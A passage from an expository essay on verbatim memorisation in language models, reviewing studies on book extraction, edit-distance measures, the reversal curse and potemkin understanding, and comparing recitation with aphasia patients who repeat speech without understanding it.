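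A yes-or-no result doesn't show how likely the model is to recite the passage in ordinary use, where the software often draws tokens at random. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates the probability of the exact continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its 50 tokens. One run of the model over the whole passage gives all 50 probabilities, so there is no need to generate thousands of samples. The paper assumes a common setting in which the software draws each token from the 40 most probable ones, and it counts a passage as recited if the continuation's probability is at least 0.1 percent, or one success in a thousand attempts. To reach that threshold, the correct tokens must have a geometric mean probability of about 87 percent.

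The chance that a model will match a passage it has not seen is far below one in a thousand. The researchers ran the same test on a novel published in 2025, after the Llama models they were studying had been trained. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage had a probability as high as one in a quadrillion. If a model reproduces 50 tokens of original prose exactly, coincidence is therefore not a realistic explanation.

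### Allowing a few edits

A continuation with one misplaced comma fails an exact test. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) also counted continuations within a small edit distance of the original. Edit distance is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other.

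Suppose the source reads "the child paints flowers" and the model writes "the small child paints", with each word as one token. Comparing them position by position gives three mismatches out of four. The edit distance is 2, because deleting "small" and adding "flowers" turns the model's text into the source. Each cell in the table below gives the edit distance between the model's words down to that row and the source's words up to that column.

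| | (nothing) | the | child | paints | flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(nothing)** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **the** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **small** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **child** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **paints** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The first row and column simply count words. Every other cell is the smallest of three numbers:

- the cell above plus 1, for deleting the model's latest word
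- the cell to the left plus 1, for inserting the source's latest word
- the cell diagonally up and to the left, plus 1 if the two latest words differ and plus 0 if they match

The bottom right cell gives the distance between the full texts.

The 2026 study allowed up to five edits in 50 tokens and estimated the total probability of all continuations within that distance. There are too many to check individually, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives more than a trillion ways to replace just one or two tokens out of 50. The researchers kept the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, which left up to 800 complete ones at the end, and added up the probabilities of those that were close enough. Because this search misses some continuations, the result is a lower bound on the total.

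Llama 1 13B failed the standard test on one passage from *The Great Gatsby* because choosing the most probable token at each step produced a slightly different text. When sampling tokens instead, the model had a 14 percent chance of producing the exact words and at least a 72 percent chance of coming within five edits.

### How much models recite

In 2025, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta used to train its Llama models. They picked half the books at random and chose the rest deliberately, including popular titles and books by authors who were suing Meta, so the results do not represent the whole collection.

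Most models recited little or nothing from most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B, which recited only about 0.6 percent of random passages from Books3, could recite essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*, piece by piece. The researchers also measured the share of each book's text, counted in characters, that fell within at least one recited passage. For the same model, this share was about 96 percent for the first Harry Potter book, 49 percent for *The Alchemist* and less than 0.4 percent for the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*.

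The amount recited also depends on the length of the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B recited about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts. A model's failure to continue a short excerpt is therefore weak evidence that it has not stored the text.

When a model recites a book in pieces, someone still has to supply the beginning of each piece. The researchers showed that Llama 3.1 70B needed almost no help to recite Harry Potter. They gave it "Mr. and Mrs. D", the start of the first sentence, and then fed its own output back to it. Whenever it stopped at the end of a chapter, they inserted the next chapter heading. The resulting text scored 0.992 for similarity to the book, where 1 means identical. Most of the differences were in spacing, capitalisation and other formatting, though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph.

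The table shows the percentage of passages recited in the 2026 study under three progressively looser measures. The Wikipedia and email passages are the openings of articles and messages, while the book passages overlap and cover each book from start to finish.

| Model and text | Most probable continuation is exact | Exact text has probability of at least 0.1% | Text within five edits has probability of at least 0.1% |
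|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B, Wikipedia | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Pythia 12B, emails from the company Enron | 3.8 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Llama 2 70B, *Orlando* | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama 2 70B, *Winnie the Pooh* | 3.8 | 10.9 | 15.6 |
| Llama 2 70B, *The Great Gatsby* | 7.2 | 20.9 | 32.3 |

The standard test misses about half of the recitation that the near-verbatim measure finds in the emails, and more than half in every other row. Larger models also recite more. By the near-verbatim measure, Llama 2 7B recited 1.2 percent of *The Great Gatsby*, and the 70B version recited 20.9 percent.

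### What the edits change

For 1,289 passages of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 2 70B had no chance of producing the exact text but was still likely enough to come within five edits of it. These examples show the difference between the source text and the model's most probable close version. The first two are from *The Great Gatsby*, the third from *Winnie the Pooh* and the last from *Orlando*.

| Source text | Model's version | Probability of exact passage | Probability within five edits |
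|---|---|---|---|
| "that afternoon whe Daisy" | "that afternoon when Daisy" | 0% | 86.3% |
| "full of money— that" | "full of money—that" | 0% | 82.2% |
| "honey-comb" | "honeycomb" | 0% | 64.3% |
| "parrot and swan" | "parrot, and swan" | 0.07% | 40.8% |

The first source contains a typing error. A probability of exactly zero means that at some point the required token was not among the model's 40 most probable tokens, so the software could not select it. Instead, the model produced the passage with "when" 63 percent of the time.

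The model's correction resembles those of the patients who heard a sentence like "The boys is playing outside" and repeated it with "are". But the patients heard only the faulty sentence, whereas the training data probably also contained copies of the novel with the word spelled correctly, and the model may have been reciting one of those. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the edits could reflect different editions as well as learned variation in how people write. The model's correction is therefore weaker evidence of linguistic knowledge than the patients' corrections.

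All four edits preserve the meaning by keeping nearly all the words. A model that had stored only the gist would be more likely to use synonyms or reorder the sentence, as Llama-2-7b did with the passage from *Pale Fire* after losing its token heads. Most paraphrases of that kind would have too many edits to count as near-verbatim.

An edit-distance criterion would also accept some changes that alter meaning. In a sentence about an Academy Award, OLMo 2 13B replaced "Executive Committee" with "Award Committee", which names a different body but counts as one edit, the same as changing a hyphen. Inserting "not" would also count as one edit. Edit distance measures similarity of form, and the study did not separately measure how often the edits preserve meaning.

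### Why a model produces an exact match

The Academy Award sentence came from a Wikipedia page created in January 2026, after OLMo 2's training. The researchers had included new pages to check for false matches, and they traced this match to standard wording that Wikipedia has used on similar pages since at least 2012. A new document can contain old passages, so anyone checking for recitation has to search for the passage rather than the title or date.

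Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted exact matches by their likely cause. They used a public list of every passage in the training data for which a Pythia model, given 32 tokens, produced the next 32. If the training data contained at least six copies, they attributed the match to duplication. This was the largest group and included software licences, religious texts and standard wording from web pages. If the passage repeated itself or counted upwards, as in "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3", they concluded that the model could have predicted it from the pattern without having seen it before. They called the remaining cases recollection.

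These remaining cases made up 4.5 percent of the matches in the smallest model and 11.3 percent in the largest, which had 12 billion parameters. This suggests that larger models store rare text better. However, the category contains everything the other two rules miss, and many of its examples were legal or religious passages that closely resembled common ones. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) later compared other groupings, including some with a category for guesses and others that merge recollection with reconstruction.

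Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, are more sceptical that models store text after seeing it only once. Of the passages that Pythia 6.9B recited in their sample, 94 percent occurred at least once in every five million training examples. They examined the other 6 percent by hand and found an alternative explanation for each:

- 54 percent followed a template, with the variable details usually already in the prompt.
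- 21 percent were variants of more common texts, with different spacing, punctuation or wording.
- 17 percent continued a number sequence or a repetition, which a model can do by copying from the prompt.
- 8 percent combined common patterns according to a rule that the prompt made clear.

They also tested single exposure directly by inserting each new passage into the training data only once. At best, with 128 examples in each training step, the 6.9B model reproduced only about 12 tokens in a row. When the passage's tokens were in random order, it reproduced about five. Pythia's original training used 1,024 examples per step, which further dilutes the effect of each one. True storage after one exposure is therefore very unlikely in models of that size, but it remains possible in much larger ones.

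### Evidence that recitation uses general language ability

Huang and colleagues argue against the idea that a model keeps its memorised text in a separate store, which could be removed without harming anything else. They took partly trained Pythia models and continued training two copies of each. One copy received the normal data, and the other received the same data with a few new passages repeated at regular intervals. Any difference between the copies should therefore come from those passages.

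Models with more prior training, which were better at predicting language, memorised longer stretches of the new passages. In most cases they also memorised ordinary text better than the same tokens in random order. A memory store that worked independently of language should not depend so much on whether the text makes sense.

The other copy of the model, which had never seen the memorised passages, also predicted about a quarter of their tokens correctly. A model doesn't need to store every word of a text to recite it, because ordinary prediction supplies some of them. In another test, the researchers replaced the model's internal state at each prompt token with its state on unrelated text, and many recited tokens did not change. A closing bracket, for example, depended on the opening bracket before it rather than on the original prompt.

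Next, they transferred internal states from the copy that had memorised the passages to the copy that had not. The second copy could then produce the next one or two memorised tokens, but almost never four in a row. In most layers, more than half of the successful transfers still worked when the second copy processed the transferred state with its own components. In a few of the lowest layers, only about 30 percent did, so those layers probably held some of the memorised information.

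The researchers also tried published methods for making a small model, GPT-Neo 125M, forget particular passages. After two of these methods, the original prompts still produced 22 percent of the passages in full. Slightly longer or shorter prompts, or prompts with a word replaced by a similar one, raised this to 56 percent. The methods had mostly blocked one way of reaching the text rather than removing the text.

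### Separating recitation from reasoning

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, had more success with a different approach, based on the curvature of the loss. The loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, and its curvature describes how sharply the loss rises when the parameters change in a particular direction. Some small changes steeply raise the loss on a memorised passage. But the directions of these changes differ from passage to passage, so the loss looks almost flat along them when averaged over many texts. Directions that many texts rely on keep a high average curvature.

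The researchers therefore removed the directions with the lowest average curvature. For a matrix of parameters W, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens. At each token, record the input to the matrix, a, and the gradient g, which measures how the loss changes with the matrix's output.
2. Average the products of these vectors to get A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ]. Find the main directions of A (vⱼ, with strengths μⱼ) and of G (uᵢ, with strengths λᵢ).
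3. Rewrite W as a sum of components Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ. The estimated curvature of each component is λᵢμⱼ.
4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for 60 percent of the total, and delete the rest.

They did this to two matrices in each of three feed-forward networks in OLMo 2 7B. The table shows how much of its original performance the model retained.

| Ability | Performance retained |
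|---|---|
| Reciting training passages exactly | 3% |
| Reciting historical quotations exactly | 16% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering questions with the source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

In one arithmetic problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before about three flocks of sheep but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78 percent on the names of companies' chief executives but hardly changed on some common facts, such as countries' largest cities.

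Exact recitation may be easier to disrupt than reasoning. A small loss of accuracy on each token is enough to spoil a long exact match, whereas a multiple-choice test requires one correct answer. The edit did cause some general harm, raising perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about ordinary text, from 19.0 to 22.8. However, an earlier method that the researchers tried for comparison raised perplexity slightly more and still left 60 percent of the quotations intact, so general damage alone doesn't explain the result.

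It is less clear that the drop in recitation depends on curvature. A simpler edit, which deleted the weakest components of the matrices in one layer without measuring curvature, reduced recitation of the quotations to 17.5 percent with about the same perplexity. The researchers had also used memorised passages to choose which layers to edit, so the choice favoured a strong effect on recitation.

The two studies can be reconciled. A model can rely on its general language ability to recite and also need specialised directions that logical reasoning hardly uses. Deleting those directions would stop the recitation and spare the reasoning, as Merullo and colleagues found, while everything else recitation depends on would remain part of ordinary prediction, as Huang and colleagues argue. The evidence does not point to one place where the text is stored, since one study found signs of it in the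 lowest layers of a very small model and the other disrupted recitation in later layers of a larger one.

This is only half of a double dissociation. The edited model resembles a person with conduction aphasia, who loses exact wording but keeps much of the ability to use language. A model that matched transcortical sensory aphasia would lose its reasoning but still recite, and neither study produced such a model.

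## Whether a model can use what it can recite

The nearest equivalent of a patient who repeats speech without understanding it would be a model that recites a text but cannot use the information in it. Researchers have nearly produced one by controlling a small model's training data, without damaging the model.

### Biographies that a model could recite but not use

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people. They randomly assigned each one a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, then added the city of the employer's headquarters. Each biography stated these six facts in six sentences, always in the same order. One began "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and ended with her job at Meta Platforms in Menlo Park.

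The experiment had three steps:

1. Train a model from scratch on the biographies alone, until it predicts the first token of each fact correctly more than 99 percent of the time.
2. Train it further on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?"
3. Ask the same kinds of question about the other half. The model has learned their biographies but has never seen a question about them.

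The model could learn almost all the answers in step 2, but in step 3 it got only 9.7 percent right on average. Some of those correct answers were probably guesses, since always answering "New York" to the question about the employer's city would be right 13.7 percent of the time. The model did best on birth dates, at 33 percent. A larger model, with 682 million parameters, still failed after going through the biographies 1,350 times.

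Allen-Zhu and Li then changed the biographies and repeated the experiment.

| Biographies of each person in training | Correct answers in step 3 |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with the facts in random order | 4.4% |
| Five, with different wording but the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same wording but different orders | 70% |
| Five, with different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

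A model trained on five varied biographies of Anya Forger can answer where she was born, but a model trained many times on a single biography usually can't, even though the facts are the same in both cases.

### Why variation matters

In the standard biography, the employer comes after four other facts, so a model can learn to predict "Meta Platforms" from all the text before it, including the birth date and the university, without connecting the employer with the name. A question supplies only the name. If the order of the facts varies, the employer sometimes comes first, and the model then has to predict it from the name alone. The effect of order also explains why the model did best on birth dates, which always came straight after the name.

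Allen-Zhu and Li checked this explanation with probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from the model's internal state. In the model trained on single biographies, a probe for the employer was right only about 2 percent of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where it reached nearly 100 percent. In the model trained on five varied biographies, probes for all six facts were nearly perfect before the first fact appeared. When the researchers gave the models only a person's name, the probes' accuracy closely tracked the models' accuracy on questions.

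The single-biography model resembles Geschwind's patient, who could finish a proverb if someone began it but did not answer questions. The comparison is limited because the model's problem was retrieval. It could answer questions about the people in step 2, so it had learned to handle the questions themselves, but it lacked a link from a name to the facts about that person. Patients with transcortical sensory aphasia have lost access to the meanings of words, and an extra cue would not restore that access.

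Two further experiments show that a model can sometimes use a text it has seen in only one version. In the first, the researchers mixed questions about half of the people into the training from the start, and accuracy on the other half rose to 86.6 percent. They compare this to studying for a test, because the model learned facts from the questions before connecting them with the biographies. In the second, they added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each and asked the practice questions only about them. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect.

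Large commercial models are trained on text that describes many people in many different wordings, so they probably would not fail as completely as these small models did. They are most likely to fail on facts that appear in few places, always in similar text.

### Later work on rote learning

In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) report a result that seems to contradict the biography experiments. They took models that had already been through ordinary training and made them memorise invented pairs of names, such as Gene Finley and Cody Ross, joined by a meaningless symbol. They then trained the models briefly on half of the pairs, phrased as real questions such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?"

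In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this second step raised average accuracy from 36 to 76 percent, including on pairs it had not practised as questions. More rote learning beforehand helped. On newly worded questions about authors, accuracy was 35 percent after three passes through the pairs and 98 percent after 20. A single practice question was enough to reach about 75 percent. The models could also answer in languages that the researchers had not used for practice. The scoring was lenient, since an answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in 50 tokens.

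These results fit Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation better than they first appear to. Each memorised line contained one name, the symbol and the other name, so the model had no earlier facts to rely on and had to link the names directly. It had also learned from ordinary text what a mother is. A model can use a fact it learned by rote, but it has trouble when it learned the fact only in response to a cue that the question does not contain.

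In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) tested more natural text. They had GPT-4o invent events and write about them in the style of news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries, social media feeds and corporate documents. It also wrote fact sheets listing the people, places and other details. Models trained on the fact sheets memorised them almost perfectly but improved least on multiple-choice questions about the events, while those trained on the varied documents improved most.

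The experiment cannot separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, because there were far fewer fact sheets than documents and the models saw each fact sheet more often. Accuracy also rose on questions about events that the researchers had left out of training, so part of the improvement must have come from the models getting used to the invented material in general rather than from learning particular facts.

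### The reversal curse

A model can also learn a fact in only one direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They wrote 30 versions of each fact but always kept the name and the description in the same order. Then they asked questions in both directions.

| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
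|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When asked who directed the film, the model gave "Daphne Barrington" no higher a probability than a random name from the training data. Varying the wording of the training sentences did not help here because every version put the name and the film in the same order. Models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so they were capable of the inference.

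The researchers also asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79 percent of the time. When they gave it the parents' names and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33 percent of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not identify her son. This is less direct evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order of the names appeared in GPT-4's training data.

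The cause is that training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A but does not require the model to predict A after B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves for a simplified model that training only on forward facts leaves the parameters needed for the reverse direction at zero. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that even trillions of tokens do not remove the problem, because many facts remain rare in any collection of text. They greatly improved performance on reversed questions by training models on text in both directions, with names kept intact.

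A model that answers correctly in both directions may have stored each direction separately, rather than a single fact it can use either way. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) probed models trained with methods that reduce the reversal curse, and the results suggested that these models store the two directions as separate entries. A fair test also needs a true inverse, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) stresses. "Mary is Tom's mother" implies that Tom is Mary's child, but swapping the names gives "Tom is Mary's mother", which is false.

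Newer models still show the effect, but much more mildly. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia. Among facts that GPT-5 had stored, it recalled 82.9 percent when the question followed the order of the source and 74 percent when the question reversed it. Letting the model reason before answering narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than the others, so the models could recognise answers they failed to produce. GPT-5's 74 percent is not directly comparable with GPT-4's 33 percent because the questions were different, but leading models no longer show the complete failure seen in 2023. Even the newest models in this study date from late 2025.

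### Facts that large models complete but do not recall

The same study contains the closest parallel in large models to the biography experiments. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, Calderon and colleagues gave it the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appeared, then had it complete the sentence or answer a question added to the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded for 95 to 98 percent of the 2,150 facts. But when asked without the passage, these models failed to recall roughly 26 to 34 percent of the facts.

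Part of this gap comes from the scoring. A model got credit for storing a fact if it passed either of two tests, but credit for knowing it only if it passed all four questions, two of which were reversed. A passage of about 100 words also gives more clues than a short question.

The comparison between rare and popular facts is more informative because both were scored the same way. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of facts from the least visited pages and 99.5 percent from the most visited. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 63.3 percent of the rare ones and 84.6 percent of the popular ones. As in the small models, a fact that appeared in fewer contexts during training seems harder to recall in a new one. Unlike the small models, these models did about equally well whether a question stayed close to the source's wording or used more natural phrasing.

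Reasoning before answering reduced the failures to 11 or 12 percent. It recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20 percent of those they had not stored. None of the questions required several steps, so the researchers think reasoning mainly helped the models find the answer. For example, writing down related facts could supply cues that the question left out.

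### Definitions that a model states but does not apply

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven models could define and apply 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. The table shows how often they then failed to apply a concept they had defined correctly.

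| Task | Average failure rate | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example of the concept | 28% | 24%, 33% |
| Produce an example that meets certain conditions | 40% | 23%, 62% |
| Edit something so that it does or does not fit the concept | 40% | 29%, 52% |

The paper gives the first rate as 0.55 because it doubles the share of wrong answers, so that guessing would score 1. The table lists the share without doubling, so guessing would score 50 percent.

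Mancoridis and colleagues call a failure of this kind a potemkin, after the fake Potemkin villages. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. A person who can define a haiku can usually recognise one, so the definition is good evidence of understanding. If models fail in other ways, the same definition is much weaker evidence.

In one example, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the word did not rhyme. The researchers believe no human would show this combination. But GPT-4o both defined the scheme and recognized the mistake, so it may have had trouble producing a rhyme rather than understanding what one is. People with transcortical motor aphasia also understand more than they can produce.

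The researchers tested consistency more generally by asking models for an example or a non-example of a concept and later asking them to classify it. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. In another test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, then graded their own answers and some deliberately wrong ones. Their grades differed from the expected grades in 31 percent of cases. One of Anthropic's Claude models, for instance, correctly answered a question about second cousins, then wrote a similar question, answered it "third cousins", and later marked that answer wrong.

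*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the study has no human comparison group. Students also memorise definitions they cannot apply, so the claim that people would not fail in this way needs evidence. The researchers offer only examples of mistakes they think a person who understood the concept would not make. The post also criticises the doubling of error rates and halves all the figures to correct for it. But the paper doubled only the classification rates in the main experiment, so the 40 percent failure rates for producing and editing examples should not be halved.

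A model may also put together a correct definition in its own words instead of reciting one. The study therefore shows a gap between defining and applying, but it doesn't show that recitation caused the gap. The seven models in the main experiment date from early 2025 or before, and no rerun on newer models appears to have been published, so the failure rates may not hold for newer models.

### Comprehension of passages that a model recites

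The most direct test would be to find passages a model can recite, match them with similar passages it can't, and ask it comprehension questions about both. No such experiment appears to have been published. Several studies come close, and their results differ.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Speak, Memory* (2023) | Dating passages from the books GPT-4 knew best and least | Average error of 0.6 years for the best-known books and 14.5 years for the least known |
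| *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (2024) | Recognising the form of poems, 41 percent of which GPT-4 had probably memorised | Memorisation may help, but the evidence is inconclusive |
| *On Classification with Large Language Models in Cultural Analytics* (2024) | Classifying passages that three models had or had not memorised | No significant link in any of 29 comparisons |
| *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025) | Understanding idioms that models had or had not memorised | Better on memorised idioms, by up to 15.8 percentage points |

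None of these studies found that models understand memorised text worse, but better results on memorised text do not show that memorising it helped. A famous book has reviews, study guides and an encyclopedia entry, and a common idiom has many published explanations, all of which could also improve a model's results. *Speak, Memory* acknowledges that GPT-4 could have recognised a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* and recalled the novel's date, which would require no understanding of the passage.

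A better comparison could use passages from a single novel, since Cooper and colleagues found that how much a model recites varies within the same book. Both sets of passages would then share an author, a style and much of the published commentary. Some differences would remain, because people quote the best-known passages more often and write more about them. The questions would have to be about details that nobody is likely to have discussed.

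Two studies suggest that familiarity with a text can hide a model's weaknesses. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) found that models did better on riddles they had memorised, but worse when the researchers altered those riddles so that the old answer no longer fitted. *Neo-Classic* (2026) examines classical Chinese poetry, in which models can often complete famous couplets with more than 90 percent accuracy. When asked to put the lines of a poem in the right order, standard models almost always failed, and Gemini 3 Pro, a reasoning model, scored at most 36 percent. Human experts scored only 48 percent, so failing this task is weak evidence that a reader does not understand the poem.

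### Answering questions about a text that a model cannot quote

People can usually answer questions about a novel they could not quote, and models seem able to do the same. In *NovelQA* (2024), GPT-4 answered 60.94 percent of multiple-choice questions about novels correctly without access to the text. When it had to write its own answers, which makes lucky guesses less likely, it got 34.3 percent right. The study did not test whether GPT-4 could recite the novels. But Cooper and colleagues found that most of the models they tested could recite little of most books, so probably not all of these answers depended on exact recall.

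Models can also summarise books from memory. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's and Gemini 2.5 Flash's summaries of 25 well-known books, written with and without the full text. Summaries based on the text were usually better, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and a few others, those from memory often were. A model could have learned the plot of *Hamlet* from other people's summaries, so a good summary from memory is also uncertain evidence of what it learned from the play itself.

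Invented documents avoid that problem because nobody has written about them elsewhere. In experiments by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, models' accuracy on questions about such documents began to rise within the first few passes through them, well before the strongest models could recite them all. Accuracy also rose on questions about events left out of training, so it is hard to say how many particular facts the models had learned by then.

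## What a matching output is evidence of

The argument from patients to models has four steps:

1. Some people reproduce speech exactly without comprehending it.
2. Exact reproduction therefore does not entail comprehension.
3. Language models have ways of reproducing text that do not require its meaning.
4. A verbatim match from a model is therefore weak evidence that the model understands the text.

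One genuine case of a patient who repeats speech without understanding it shows that reproduction does not entail comprehension. It does not show that a model's verbatim match is weak evidence of understanding, because evidence can be strong without being conclusive. A positive result on a good medical test, for example, does not entail that a person has the disease, but makes it much more likely. A verbatim match is weak evidence only if models would often produce one without understanding, and we cannot learn how often that happens from facts about patients.

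A tape recorder also reproduces speech exactly without understanding it, but patients are a closer precedent for language models because they know a great deal about language. Diesfeldt's patient corrected faulty grammar, and Geschwind's patient completed proverbs and learned new songs. If the patients understood as little as they seemed to, a speaker can have considerable linguistic knowledge and reproduce a sentence perfectly, yet be unable to use its meaning.

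### Did the patients understand more than they showed?

Echoing can make a patient's comprehension score too low. A patient may understand "point to the cup" but repeat the words instead of pointing, and the examiner would record a failure. This may have happened to the former professor of mathematics.

Echoing cannot explain every low comprehension score. The taxi driver with transcortical sensory aphasia echoed little, yet his comprehension of speech was extremely poor. Heavy echoing also doesn't always lower the score. The two people with progressive supranuclear palsy echoed a great deal and still did well.

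The argument also holds if these patients understood a little. Someone who repeats nearly everything correctly but understands a tenth of it still shows that accurate repetition is a poor guide to comprehension. Evidence that all such patients understood nearly everything they repeated would defeat the first step, but nobody has produced it.

### Patients once understood the language

The adults in these studies learned to speak before their illness, when they could understand what people said. Their ability to repeat may depend on knowledge they acquired by understanding, whereas a model has a completely different history. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) similarly argues that even if language and thought use different mechanisms in the healthy adult brain, they did not necessarily develop separately. *Commentary on Thomas*, which discusses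 developmental disorders, warns against uncritically applying the usual logic of dissociation to any disorder, congenital or acquired.

The objection is a good reason not to treat a model as a kind of patient. It weakens the four steps less, because separate evidence supports the claim about models. Induction heads can copy random tokens, which have no meaning to use. Llama-2-7b also kept copying English words after researchers disabled the heads it needed for translation and synonyms.

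Huang and colleagues found that models use their general language ability to memorise text, and that ability may include some use of meaning. The third step is therefore better supported for copying than for reciting memorised text.

### What opposite deficits can show

When the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber defined double dissociation in 1955, he required the two patients to have damage in different parts of the brain. He thought such a pair gave "conclusive proof" that two functions are separate. Davies argues in *Double Dissociation* (2010) that this conclusion is an inference to the best explanation. Separate components would explain the two patients, but researchers have to compare that explanation with other possible ones.

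Some of these alternatives come from computer models. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) damaged a network based on models of deep dyslexia that he had built with Tim Shallice. Damage to one pathway mainly impaired abstract words, and damage to another mainly impaired concrete ones. But because the damage was random, either pathway could produce either deficit. Two patients with opposite problems might therefore have damage to the same component. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a much simpler electrical system and concludes that double dissociations typically do not reveal a system's modules.

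Plaut's result matters for aphasia because the most striking cases, such as mixed transcortical aphasia, are rare. If neurologists describe only the most extreme cases among hundreds, chance differences in the damage could explain some of the contrast between them.

Several psychologists, including Dunn and Kirsner in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003), have asked what pattern would be more convincing. Dunn and Kirsner had earlier identified a stronger pattern, the reversed association, which Kadlec and van Rooij describe as sufficient to infer at least two underlying processes. The invented scores below illustrate this pattern.

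| Invented patient | Repetition (out of 10) | Comprehension (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Global aphasia | 1 | 1 |
| Conduction aphasia | 3 | 8 |
| Transcortical sensory aphasia | 9 | 2 |

The last two patients' scores alone could be explained by a single process that helped repetition and hindered comprehension. The first patient's scores rule this out, because comprehension rises and then falls as repetition improves from 1 to 3 to 9. This cannot happen if one process always moves each score in the same direction. Real patients with these three types of aphasia show roughly this pattern. It implies at least two processes, but they could overlap and need not be separate modules.

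The argument about verbatim output requires only a single dissociation, in which people repeat what they do not understand, and does not depend on modules. Chater rejects double dissociation as a general method for finding modules, but points out that even a single dissociation can be a powerful constraint if whole classes of theory cannot reproduce it. This one rules out any theory in which people can repeat a sentence only by understanding it.

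Modules matter more for the claim that models have separate heads for copying tokens and for carrying meaning. Researchers have an advantage over neurologists here because they choose which heads to switch off. Davies notes that neuropsychologists also assume all healthy people have the same mental components. That assumption is doubtful for models, since the two kinds of head were much more distinct in the Llama models than in Pythia. It may not hold for every patient either, if the taxi driver's right hemisphere was unusually good at repetition before his stroke.

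### How far a match should change an estimate

Bayes' rule gives how much a piece of evidence should change an estimate. The change depends on how probable the evidence would be if the model understood the text, compared with how probable it would be if the model did not.

Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model understands a passage. The examiner asks for an exact copy, which a model would produce 95 percent of the time if it understood the passage and 90 percent of the time if it did not. These numbers, like all the others in this example, are invented. If the model produces the copy, the new estimate is:

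(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.475 / 0.925 ≈ 51%

Now suppose the examiner instead asks a question about the passage, which a model would answer correctly 90 percent of the time with understanding and 20 percent of the time without it. A correct answer changes the estimate much more:

(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 82%

A model is more likely to copy a text than to answer a question about it correctly, whether or not it understands the text. A correct answer is still better evidence of understanding, because understanding changes the chance of a correct answer much more than the chance of a copy.

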